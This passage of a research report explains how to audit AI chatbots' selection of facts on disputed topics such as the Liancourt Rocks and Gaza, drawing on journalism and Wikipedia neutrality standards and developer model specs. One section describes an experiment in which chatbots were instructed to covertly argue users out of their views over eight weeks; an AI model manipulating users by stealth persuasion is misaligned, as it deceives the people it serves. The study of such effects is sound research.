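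Experts who scored chatbots found a similar difference between tone and content. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, covered 30 topics in 15 countries, such as secularism in France and the caste system in India. For each topic, a local or subject expert wrote or checked a one-paragraph description. Other experts then put short, neutral questions to the free versions of eight chatbots, in English and local languages, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

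| Quality | What the experts looked for | Lowest and highest country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No partisan or campaigning language | 3.75 to 4.69 |
| Tone | A restrained, professional style | 4.00 to 4.56 |
| Factuality | Correct facts, dates, people and causes | 3.75 to 4.38 |
| Balance | The relevant sides, without one-sided omissions | 3.38 to 4.12 |

Balance, the quality closest to curation, has the lowest scores. Answers about French secularism were calm, but they often left out the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools, the 2010 ban on face coverings and the 2021 law against "separatism". On West Papua, where a movement seeks independence from Indonesia, the chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and said less about alleged abuses by the security forces than local reporting does.

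Most of the topics are domestic, so these scores are little help in judging answers about disputes between states. Dragomir and colleagues also accept that another panel might have scored the answers differently. A more basic limitation is that a developer cannot work out from a balance score of 3.5 which facts to add, and the score contains nothing that another researcher could check.

A neutral-sounding model does not necessarily cover more viewpoints either. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well models' answers represented their own views, and calculated the share of viewpoints each answer covered. They then compared the results with another study's ratings of political slant. Across the seven models in both studies, those that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41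 between coverage and neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish that the two conflict (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50), but the results provide no evidence that auditors can use one measure as a substitute for the other.

### A worked audit

An audit of curation could follow five steps:

1. Choose the disputes in advance, and include some mild ones as controls.
2. Build the inventory from sources in several countries, including some that have no stake in the dispute.
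3. Ask each question many times, in each party's language and at least one other, through the apps that people use.
4. Mark which claims each answer includes, whom it credits for them, what comes first and what is missing.
5. Compare the results between sides, languages and models.

The questions should not reveal what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints when given the user's belief. An auditor could test this effect separately by adding a line such as "I'm Korean" to some of the questions.

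The same paper offers a way to build the inventory. It split human-written answers into small claims that don't overlap, then checked which ones a model covered. The claims have to be specific, because an answer can mention the year 1905 without giving either country's argument about it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar gap in book reviews, where models covered far more of the subjects that human reviewers discussed than of the reviewers' views on them.

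For the Liancourt Rocks, an inventory with six claims per side might look like this. Answers A and B are invented. Both say that Japan and South Korea claim the islets, that South Korea controls them and that ownership is disputed.

| Claim | Side it helps | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan placed the islets under Shimane Prefecture in 1905 | Japan | yes | yes |
| No other country protested in 1905 | Japan | no | yes |
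| The prefecture licensed sea lion hunting there | Japan | no | no |
| In 1951 the United States declined to add the islets to the territories Japan would renounce | Japan | yes | yes |
| The peace treaty does not name the islets | Japan | no | yes |
| South Korea has refused to go to the International Court of Justice | Japan | yes | yes |
| A Korean record of 1454 lists two islands, one of which South Korea identifies as the islets | South Korea | no | no |
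| In 1877 Japan's government said it had nothing to do with two islands, one of which South Korea identifies as the islets | South Korea | yes | no |
| A Korean ordinance of 1900 covered "Seokdo", which South Korea takes to be the islets | South Korea | yes | yes |
| Japan acted in 1905 during its war with Russia, and took over Korea's foreign relations later that year | South Korea | yes | no |
| Japan informed Korea only in 1906 | South Korea | no | no |
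| Allied orders of 1946 took the islets out of Japan's administration | South Korea | no | no |

The basic measures are simple:

> coverage of a side = that side's claims in the answer ÷ that side's claims in the inventory
>
> coverage gap = coverage of Japan's side − coverage of South Korea's side

Answer A includes three claims from each side, so its gap is 3/6 − 3/6 = 0. Answer B includes five claims from one side and one from the other, so its gap is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Both answers score zero on a stance scale that runs from −1 (the islets are Korean) to 1 (they are Japanese).

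An assistant that replied only "Both countries claim the islets" would have a gap of zero while giving almost no information, so an audit should also report total coverage, which is 6/12 = 0.5 for both A and B. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a study of American politics, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly gave separate scores for how evenly a model wrote about the two sides and how much help it gave, because a model can look even-handed by being equally evasive with everyone.

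One lopsided answer is weak evidence, because a program that picked six of the twelve claims at random would split them 5–1 or 6–0 about 8% of the time. Averaged over 20 such answers, however, the gap would stay within about 0.13 of zero 95% of the time, so an average gap of 0.3 would be hard to explain by chance. That finding would still cover only one question, and a claim about a model in general would require testing it on many disputes.

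The auditor should keep each gap's plus or minus sign when averaging. If half of the answers split 5–1 and the other half 1–5, the average is zero and the model has no consistent lean, but every reader gets a lopsided answer. To detect this, the auditor can also report the average size of the gap, ignoring the sign. Averaging over languages can also hide a lean. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows that a model can match a whole population's opinions perfectly while getting both of the groups within it backwards. Similarly, a model that favoured Japan by 0.67 in Japanese and South Korea by 0.67 in Korean would look unbiased on average.

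### Sources, credit, order and wording

An auditor can summarise the spread of an answer's citations as an effective number of countries, which is the exponential of a quantity called Shannon entropy:

> effective number of countries = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that come from country i. Suppose an answer has ten citations, seven from one country, two from another and one from a third. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80, and exp(0.80) is about 2.2. The citations are about as varied as if they came in equal numbers from 2.2 countries, although the answer cites three. Ten citations split 3–3–2–2 among four countries give about 3.9.

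This number does not depend on which countries are cited. Five British and five American citations on the Liancourt Rocks score 2.0, as do five Japanese and five Korean ones, so the audit should also list each country's share. The result also depends on whether the auditor calculates the number for each answer or for all answers together. Ten answers that each cite sources from a different country would score 10 together, but a reader who saw one answer would see sources from only one country.

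An answer can also attribute one side's claims more often than the other's. Suppose answer A states its three Japanese claims as facts but begins each of its three Korean claims with "South Korea argues that". Its coverage gap is still zero, but it attributes 0% of the Japanese claims and 100% of the Korean ones. The difference between those shares is its attribution asymmetry. News reports on Gaza raise the same issue when they name the source of one side's figures but not the other's. Some asymmetry is reasonable. The American refusal of 1951 is on record, whereas the identification of Seokdo with the islets is an interpretation and should be attributed. A fair comparison therefore uses claims that are about equally well established.

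To measure order, the auditor can count how often each side's case comes first. If each side were equally likely to come first, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 in 20 answers would occur about 4% of the time. Before treating an uneven count as bias, the auditor should rule out chronology as the cause, since an answer that starts in 1454 will naturally start with a Korean record.

To check for loaded terms, the auditor can list each side's preferred words in advance, such as "reaffirmed" and "attempt" for Japan's decision of 1905, and count how often each appears. The auditor can also swap the countries in a prompt and see whether the wording of the response changes. Abboud and colleagues did this with 5,600 pairs of prompts about invented violations of international law. In each pair, one prompt had country A attack country B, and the other reversed the roles. A model judge scored how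 differently each of seven models treated the two versions, from 0 to 15.

The controls in that study are worth copying. Some control pairs used fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and others used real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls. Abboud and colleagues also measured how much inconsistency came from rewording the opening sentence alone. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to this baseline, compared with 0.57 points for the controls. Differences in the depth of argument were nearly as large after a rewording as after a swap, so an auditor without the baseline would have mistaken ordinary variation for bias. Word choice was a better sign of bias because it showed the largest increase over the controls in six of the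 seven models.

An audit should count refusals separately. In 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for one country but not the other. Discarding those answers would remove much of the unequal treatment from the results.

Swapping the countries works for invented scenarios because the facts are identical by design. It cannot test how a model selects from real history. Japan annexed Korea, for example, but Korea never annexed Japan, so there is no reverse case to compare. Auditing selection from real history therefore depends on the inventory.

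### Can a model do the marking?

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, and many recent audits use AI models as judges. It is fairly clear whether an answer mentions the 1877 order, and a person can check this, but judging whether the answer's framing is slanted is harder, even for experts. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), experts labeled framing in news summaries, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

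A model judging a text may score it differently when told where it comes from. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, sometimes with a false author attached. The models mostly agreed with one another when no author was given. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four gave lower ratings, and the average rating from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, fell by 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

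The country where a judge model was built might also matter. In *Geopolitical Parallax*, Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025) compared 12 embedding models that they class as Chinese with 10 Western ones. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers and are not chatbots. They trained simple classifiers on those numbers, using 658 news articles that people had rated, then applied the classifiers to 1,929 machine-written news passages about Palestine. On average, the classifiers built on Western models rated a passage about 11 percentage points more likely to be subjective than those built on Chinese models did.

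Both groups scored the same passages about Palestine, so differences in the text cannot explain that gap. They could explain the study's other comparison, in which Chinese models scored passages about the United States and Western models scored passages about China. The models also differ in size and design, and Yavuz and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The study is a good reason to try judges from more than one country, but it doesn't show how far GPT and DeepSeek would disagree about a real answer.

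Abboud and colleagues checked their judge in several ways. A second judge, from another model family, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher for countries in conflict or tension, but it ranked the seven models almost identically and led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Hiding the countries' names from the judges barely changed the main judge's scores. On a random sample, the main judge agreed with two human annotators less than they agreed with each other (0.69 compared with 0.81). Comparisons between models or languages are therefore safer to report than the scores themselves.

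An auditor of real disputes can hide from judges which model wrote an answer and which outlets it cites, but not which countries it discusses, because judges need to know that a claim is about Japan. The auditor can also have speakers of each language check a sample by hand. Distorted claims should be marked separately from missing ones, and an answer that gets South Korea's case wrong shouldn't count as covering it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which studies AI summaries of European Parliament debates, similarly distinguishes omitting a group's voice from misreporting its position.

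### Which selection would count as unbiased?

Every measure of skew compares an answer with a reference point, which for the coverage gap is equal space for each side. That standard seems fair for the Liancourt Rocks, where each side can point to real documents. It would be a bad standard for the massacre at Bucha, where an answer with as many claims from Moscow as from Kyiv would create false balance by presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

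Auditors could weight viewpoints by how many people hold them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give an example in which an answer about American gun laws covers two of six viewpoints. The answer scores 0.33 if every viewpoint counts equally, and about 0.66 if each is weighted by its support, because 61% of participants held one of the two. Weighting by support may be sensible within a country, but it makes little sense between countries. Japan has about 123 million people and South Korea about 52 million, so weighting by population would give Japan about 70% of the space in an answer about the islets.

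Galeazzi and colleagues compared each outlet's choice of events with the pool of all events that at least one outlet had covered. This method avoids having to judge which events are important. For an international dispute, however, the pool would depend on how much each country publishes, so a government could shift the standard by publishing more articles. For a war with little coverage, the pool may omit some parties entirely.

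An auditor could also ask the people concerned whether an answer represents their view. In the American study, an answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it said, on average, that the answer mostly represented them. An auditor could show the paragraphs about the islets to Japanese and Korean readers and ask both groups the same question. The readers would then judge the coverage instead of the auditor, but people can feel well represented by a false account, so someone still has to check the facts. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on representing diverse human preferences, published up to October 2026, and found none that met their criteria for testing a model's coverage of viewpoints country by country.

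The people who write the inventory also affect the result. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* took its 109 historical events from Wikipedia and used the viewpoints of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Its researchers acknowledge that they therefore described the Korean War from American and British perspectives but not Korean ones. A model could match every viewpoint in the dataset without including a Korean one.

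The way an auditor divides up claims can create a gap even when the answer hasn't changed. Suppose the auditor splits South Korea's claim about the timing of 1905 into three claims, about the war with Russia, Korea's loss of control over its foreign relations, and the annexation of 1910. If answer A mentions all three, its coverage of the Korean side rises from 3/6 to 5/8, and its gap moves from zero to −0.125.

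Two governments' lists can also omit the same facts. *NewsLens* (2026), a system that compares opposing accounts of the news, has a category for facts that both accounts leave out. For Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, that category included independent verification of casualty figures. The test had only 15 cases, but the possibility of shared omissions is a reason to draw part of the inventory from aid organisations, courts, historians and the people who live in the disputed area.

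A practical approach is to have three teams, one from each side and one from a third country, separately list the relevant claims, and then to run the audit with each list. If answer B favours Japan even on the Japanese team's list, the finding is hard to dismiss. If the result changes with the list, the auditors should report that. Each claim also needs a label for how well the evidence supports it, so that auditors don't penalise a model for leaving out a false claim.

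Comparing a model's answers across languages depends less on the choice of reference. If the model mentions the 1877 order in 18 of 20 Korean answers and 4 of 20 Japanese ones, Korean and Japanese readers are getting different histories, whatever the ideal answer would be. Policy Genome's monitor found its French omission this way. But a fact missing in every language can be found only by checking the answers against the inventory.

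### How large a skew matters to readers?

A measurable skew may be too small to affect anyone. Several experiments have tested how AI text changes opinions, though none of those described below concerned a dispute between countries.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which had not been told to take a political side. Those who read the GPT-4o summaries then gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.47. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for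 facts, which the experiment did not test.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised only benefits or only harms, and readers' attitudes moved in the direction of the summary. Summaries of harms had a stronger effect at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference between the two positions was too small to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence that order matters, although the study tested the position of a summary on a page, not the order of claims within an answer.

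Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied ordinary use over a longer period. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot and instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

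Expressed in standard deviations, a common unit for comparing such effects, the results are:

| Experiment | What people saw | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Covert arguments over eight weeks | 0.03 |
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o's history summaries instead of Wikipedia's | 0.14 |
| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided search summary instead of none | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

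The covert arguments had little effect partly because people rarely saw them. Four in ten participants never encountered one, and the relevant passages had a median length of 54 words per conversation. When someone asks an assistant about a war, the skewed selection is the answer itself, so the 1-point figure probably understates the effect curation can have. The 21-point figure probably overstates it, since that chatbot was meant to change people's minds. The two studies of summaries more closely resemble looking up a contested event, but they measured opinions right after reading, and nobody knows how long such small shifts last.

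People can also resist a slant when they notice it. Participants who received the covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people think they are biased. A missing fact is much harder to notice than an argument, so this protection may be weaker against curation.

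AI can reduce slant as well as add it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that three browsers' AI tools wrote of American news articles, and found them broadly accurate and less politically biased than the articles. But the researchers chose the articles, so the study did not test how the tools choose sources.

An obvious experiment, still missing, is to give some readers answer A and others answer B, then ask them who has the better claim to the islets. It would need about 800 readers per version to reliably detect an effect as small as the one for GPT-4o's history summaries. Researchers should also ask readers to give the best argument for each side, because an omission can limit what people know without changing their opinion.

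## What do journalism and Wikipedia require of a neutral account?

An auditor who counts each side's claims still has to decide how much space each side deserves. Broadcasters, news agencies and Wikipedia faced this problem long before AI companies did. Suppose one government says its missile hit an arms depot, and another says the missile hit a school and killed 40 people. Each kind of organisation handles the contradiction differently.

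### Due impartiality

British broadcasters, including the BBC, must follow the code of Ofcom, the UK's media regulator. *Section five* of the code requires "due impartiality" in news. Impartiality means not favouring one side, and "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Broadcasters therefore don't have to give every view equal time or cover every argument. On major controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views, give each one due weight, and avoid misrepresenting views or facts.

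In the missile case, a British broadcaster would normally report both governments' accounts, but could spend much less time on one that the evidence contradicted. Ofcom gives no formula for how much less. The appropriate balance also depends partly on what the audience is likely to expect.

Russia's RT challenged Ofcom in court after the regulator ruled that several RT programmes from 2018 had broken its code. RT argued that other media had already made the British government's position dominant, so its own programmes didn't need to repeat it. The High Court disagreed. As the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains, the law requires each broadcaster to be impartial, whatever others have shown. In the Court of Appeal's main judgment, Vos (2021) also ruled against RT. According to Wiggin, another law firm, Vos held that a broadcaster must achieve impartiality within each programme or a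 linked series, so unlinked programmes shown at other times don't count.

Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that the 2025 edition of the BBC's editorial guidelines puts the section on impartiality before the one on accuracy. Ofcom also requires due accuracy, so the BBC still cannot treat a false account as equal to a true one.

### Attribution, loaded words and place names

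News agencies sell the same reports to customers in many countries and rely heavily on attribution, or naming who makes a claim. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to "take no side, tell all sides", to talk to sources on every side of a conflict, and not to present allegations as fact. It does not require equal space for each side, and its example is that the perpetrator of an atrocity may warrant less than the victims. A Reuters reporter would attribute the depot story and the school story to the two governments, look for evidence from the site, and state what Reuters doesn't know.

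Even a verb can favour one side. Reuters advises against "refute" because the word means "disprove", and a government that denies an accusation hasn't necessarily disproved it.

The word "terrorist" causes the most argument. The Associated Press (AP), an American agency, has advised against it since the 1990s except in quotations or with attribution. It recommends describing the specific act instead, such as a bombing or a massacre. In VOA's *Why News Outlets Are Avoiding 'Terrorist' Labels in Israel-Hamas War* (2023), AP's John Daniszewski called the word so vague and loaded that people will disagree about who is a terrorist. Wishart's *Freedom fighter or terrorist?* quotes similar rules from Reuters, the BBC and the French agency AFP. AFP will, however, report that the United States or the European Union has designated a group as terrorist.

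The BBC correspondent John Simpson explains this practice in *Why BBC doesn't call Hamas militants 'terrorists'*. He writes that the BBC often reports that governments call Hamas a terrorist organisation, but "we don't say it in our voice". Grant Shapps, then Britain's defence secretary, called the policy "verging on the disgraceful". VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, does describe the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as terrorist.

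The agencies have a commercial reason for caution too. In Ynetnews' *Who is a terrorist in AP's eyes?*, a former AP editor explains that customers on both sides of a conflict have to be able to use the reports. The editor adds that AP generally avoids calling Israeli settlements in the West Bank illegal for the same reason, despite a strong argument that they are. Avoiding a disputed word can therefore keep a well-supported legal judgement out of a story. A reporter can include the judgement by attributing it, for example by writing that the International Court of Justice considers the settlements illegal.

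Attribution helps less with place names, because a writer has to choose a name whenever they mention the place. When President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America in January 2025, AP kept the old name and acknowledged the new one. But it adopted his change from Denali to Mount McKinley. AP explained, in Sentinel Colorado, that it kept the Gulf's name because a global agency needs names that all its audiences recognise, and changed the mountain's because the mountain lies solely in the United States, where the president has authority over names. National Geographic follows a similar rule on its maps, using international practice for features that several countries share and national policy for domestic ones.

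To apply this rule, a writer has to know whose territory a place is. That is easy for the Gulf and the mountain, but Japan and South Korea disagree about who owns the Liancourt Rocks. Using the European name avoids the choice, but neither country uses that name. A naming rule can also offend the people being described. Declassified reported that Reuters limited the word "Palestine" to historical references up to 1948, and that an internal study by Reuters staff had criticised the restriction as a sign of bias.

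### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors may not publish their own findings. Its neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their support in those sources, which Wikipedia calls due weight. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't affect how much space it gets. Editors should attribute opinions, but they shouldn't present well-established facts as opinions.

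For the missile strike, editors would collect what news organisations, investigators and eventually historians had published. If most of these sources concluded that the missile hit a school, the article would say so and mention the denial more briefly. If the sources remained divided, it would present both accounts and attribute each one. What the article says therefore depends largely on which sources the editors accept as reliable.

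### False balance, the view from nowhere and indexing

Critics have long argued that balance can mislead. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Scientific assessments supported a human contribution, so treating the two views equally created a false balance.

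Defenders of neutrality can reply that the word "due" is there to prevent this. The BBC told staff that they did not need a "denier" to balance the debate on climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The BBC could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the best available science. Wars rarely have an equivalent authority. A court or a United Nations inquiry may eventually establish what a missile hit, but people will ask about it on the first day.

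The press critic Jay Rosen objects to journalism that claims authority by placing itself between the parties, as if the journalist had no viewpoint. He calls this the "view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A reporter working this way might quote both governments on the missile strike without saying that photographs show a ruined school. Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* goes further and argues that AP's supposedly neutral rules are political and help maintain the status quo.

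*The BBC's commitment to impartiality sets an example for social science* (Hammersley, 2023) defends impartiality by distinguishing facts from values. On this view, a journalist can state plainly that gunmen killed civilians and leave the moral judgement to the audience. In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. Simpson refuses to call the attackers terrorists but accepts the word "atrocities" for what they did, which is also a moral judgement.

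In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, that journalists adjust the range of views in the news to the range of debate among their own country's political elite. In the 1980s, for example, the *New York Times* published less criticism of American policy on Nicaragua when opposition in Congress faded. If a country's main parties agree about a war, its newspapers may therefore contain few objections, however common those objections are abroad.

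Bennett accepted that journalists in a democracy can reasonably give elected officials a prominent voice, unless the officials' debate leaves out what most citizens think. That is a fair defence of a newspaper written for those officials' voters, but a much weaker one of an assistant that relies on American newspapers to answer a Brazilian's question about an American war.

### How four outlets reported deaths in Israel and Gaza

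Outlets that claim to be neutral can still apply their rules unevenly. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) examined more than 14,000 articles about the war in Gaza, published from October 2023 to October 2024. The study used a language model to find every figure for civilian victims and record whether the article named a source for it. It also counted phrases that cast doubt on a figure, such as "reportedly" or "Hamas-run health ministry", and compared how often each side's civilians appeared as individuals or as a group.

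| Outlet | How often it named a source for Palestinian figures, compared with Israeli ones | Figures reported with doubt | Israeli individuals per 100 group mentions | Palestinian individuals per 100 group mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 3 times as often | 951 | 20 | 12 |
| CNN | nearly twice as often | 176 | 13 | 9 |
| *New York Times* | nearly twice as often | 166 | 16 | 8 |
| Al Jazeera English | about equally often | 93 | 7 | 9 |

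The BBC named a source for only 16.9% of its Israeli figures, which implies that it did so for about half of its Palestinian ones. Of the figures it reported with doubt, 98% were Palestinian. The larger number of Palestinian figures explains only part of this imbalance. The three Western outlets reported more than half as many Israeli figures as Palestinian ones, so if both had been doubted at the same rate, at most about two-thirds of the doubted figures would have been Palestinian.

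There are some innocent explanations. Israel kept foreign reporters out of Gaza except on visits under military control, so Western outlets could rarely check a death toll there. When reporters can't verify a number, it is good practice to name its source. The Palestinian toll also kept rising, while the Israeli toll from 7 October became a background fact that writers could repeat without a source. Al Jazeera had its own correspondents in Gaza, which may have made it more confident in Palestinian figures.

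The explanation about settled figures fits the later months better than the early ones. AlShebli and colleagues point out that Israel revised its own figures for up to six months. In November 2023, VOA still gave the Israeli toll as more than 1,400, whereas later reports put it at about 1,200. Comparing only newly announced tolls from both sides would show how much of the gap remains.

"Hamas-run" is accurate, and readers may want to know that a party to the war controls the ministry. But Israel's government was also a party to the war, and AlShebli and colleagues found no phrases that cast similar doubt on an Israeli source. VOA said that United Nations reports and even Israeli investigations had later supported the ministry's data from earlier wars. The innocent explanations probably account for part of the difference in attribution, but they don't explain why the doubt was so one-sided.

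The researchers also accuse the Western outlets of "equalizing bias" because they published roughly one story about Palestinian casualties for each story about Israeli ones, while the war had killed or injured about 20 Palestinians for every Israeli by the end of the year. Al Jazeera English published about eight stories about Palestinian casualties for each one about Israeli casualties. This charge is more debatable, because it uses the number of casualties as a guide to how many stories each side should get, which the researchers themselves call a crude baseline. Reuters and Ofcom don't allocate space by the number of dead, and the rescue of a hostage is news even on a day when many others die.

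An experiment by the same researchers suggests that sympathy can skew selection. They described a fictional war that had killed 10 civilians in a strong country and 40 in a weak one, and asked people to choose 10 victims to write about. A proportional choice would include two from the strong country. People playing journalists from the strong country chose an average of 3.7 victims from it, while those playing journalists from the weak country chose 1.8. Identification with the strong country predicted the size of the skew, but support for journalistic norms did not.

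Katz (2026) reports in *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* that a five-member panel led by Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant, will review the BBC's coverage up to October 2025. Supporters of Israel and advocates for the Palestinians have both accused the BBC of bias. Complaints from both sides don't prove that coverage is fair, since each side may be right about different stories.

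### One policy, many Wikipedias

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors. The neutral point of view policy applies to all of them, but their articles can differ a great deal. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) summarises a 2020 study in which Oeberst and colleagues compared articles about 35 conflicts between groups. Each language edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict than the opposing group.

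The editions also draw on different sources. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles about the Battle of Posada, in which a Wallachian army defeated a Hungarian one in 1330. Of the articles' 119 citations, only two were shared. This is partly because Romanian editors read Romanian books. But due weight depends on what the sources contain, so editors who follow the rule honestly can reach different results if they start with sources from different countries. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) adds that some communities have few sources in their own language and that interpretations of the policy vary somewhat between communities.

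Wikipedia's language editions can diverge whether or not their editors try to be neutral. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes research on the Hindi, Urdu and English editions' coverage of Kashmir, which differed in content and organisation although editors of all three tried to be neutral. By contrast, a small group took control of the Croatian edition, dismantled policies that supported neutrality and introduced far-right narratives and disinformation.

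These differences affect the answers of assistants that retrieve Wikipedia articles. Chatbots often cite English Wikipedia even for questions in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker who asks about Kashmir may get the English edition's selection of facts.

### What an assistant can borrow

The reasoning in the RT ruling applies well to AI assistants. An assistant doesn't know what the user has read, so it can't excuse a one-sided answer on the grounds that the user has probably heard the other side elsewhere. Ofcom's allowance for a linked series is less useful. A broadcaster can schedule a second programme to complete the first and tell viewers about it, but an assistant's user may never ask a second question. The first answer therefore needs to include the significant accounts, even if some get only a sentence.

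Attribution matters more for an assistant than for a newspaper, because the assistant can't send reporters to the scene or phone a ministry for comment, though it can search for the ministry's published statement. It may also copy how its sources attribute claims. An assistant that summarises BBC reports could easily name the source of the Palestinian death toll and state the Israeli one as fact. To avoid this, it would have to judge whether independent evidence supports each figure, regardless of how the article presents it.

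Reuters advises reporters to paraphrase more and quote less when translating a published quote back into the speaker's language. If a French politician speaks to an American newspaper, for example, a translation of the published quote back into French will almost certainly differ from the original words. An assistant that answers in Hindi from an English report of a Russian speech has the same reason to paraphrase.

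Part of due impartiality is hard to apply to an assistant that serves every country at once. Ofcom lets the audience's expectations influence what is due, but Japanese and Korean users may expect opposite accounts of the Liancourt Rocks. An assistant that followed those expectations would widen the differences between its answers in different languages. The news agencies are a closer model because they also write for customers on both sides, although their caution can lead them to omit conclusions that the evidence supports. Wikipedia's rule avoids counting national audiences, but an assistant would have to look for reliable sources in several languages to avoid repeating one edition's selection of sources.

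Journalism's and Wikipedia's correction practices hardly apply to AI models. Ofcom expects broadcasters to acknowledge significant mistakes and correct them quickly, and Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles public. A developer can improve its model, but someone who received a wrong death toll yesterday usually won't learn of the correction. Stephens's panel can review two years of BBC coverage because it was published, but an assistant's past answers are scattered across private conversations, so an outside reviewer usually has to judge the model by its answers to new questions.

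## What rules have developers and governments set for the models?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each published guidance on how their models should handle controversial subjects. Outsiders can compare a model's answers with this guidance, much as Ofcom compares British broadcasters' programmes with its code, but each AI company writes its own code and decides what counts as a breach. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write such documents. Governments have also passed laws on what companies, and sometimes anyone, may publish about a war or a border.

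### How OpenAI wants its models to divide attention

OpenAI's guidance is the Model Spec, which covers ChatGPT and the models that other companies build on. The first edition appeared in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Each rule has a level of authority, and nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the top two levels. A user or developer can override a "user-level" rule by explicitly asking for something else. Hints in the context are enough to override a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule.

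In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. This includes concealing relevant facts, "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and refusing to discuss a controversial topic. OpenAI therefore accepts that an answer can influence people simply through what it emphasizes or leaves out. But the rule applies only when the model has an agenda, so it doesn't cover a model that omits Japan's 1877 order on the Liancourt Rocks because its training text rarely mentions the order.

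Under a second, user-level rule, which applies whatever the cause, models should describe significant views fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources, and present the strongest arguments for each. They should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles due weight on Wikipedia, except that OpenAI counts acceptance as well as evidence.

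The rule does not specify whose acceptance counts when countries disagree. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, 100 UN members voted for a resolution affirming Ukraine's borders, 11 voted against and 58 abstained. Ukraine's position is therefore much more widely accepted among governments, though more Russians accept Russia's. Counting governments would hardly help with the Liancourt Rocks, because most have no stated view on who owns them.

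A view can also be widely accepted but poorly supported by evidence. If most people in a country believe their government's false account of a massacre, their belief is a reason to mention the account, since a reader may want to know what people there think, but it is a poor reason to give the account more space than the evidence against it. OpenAI's wording includes both acceptance and evidence as standards without ranking them.

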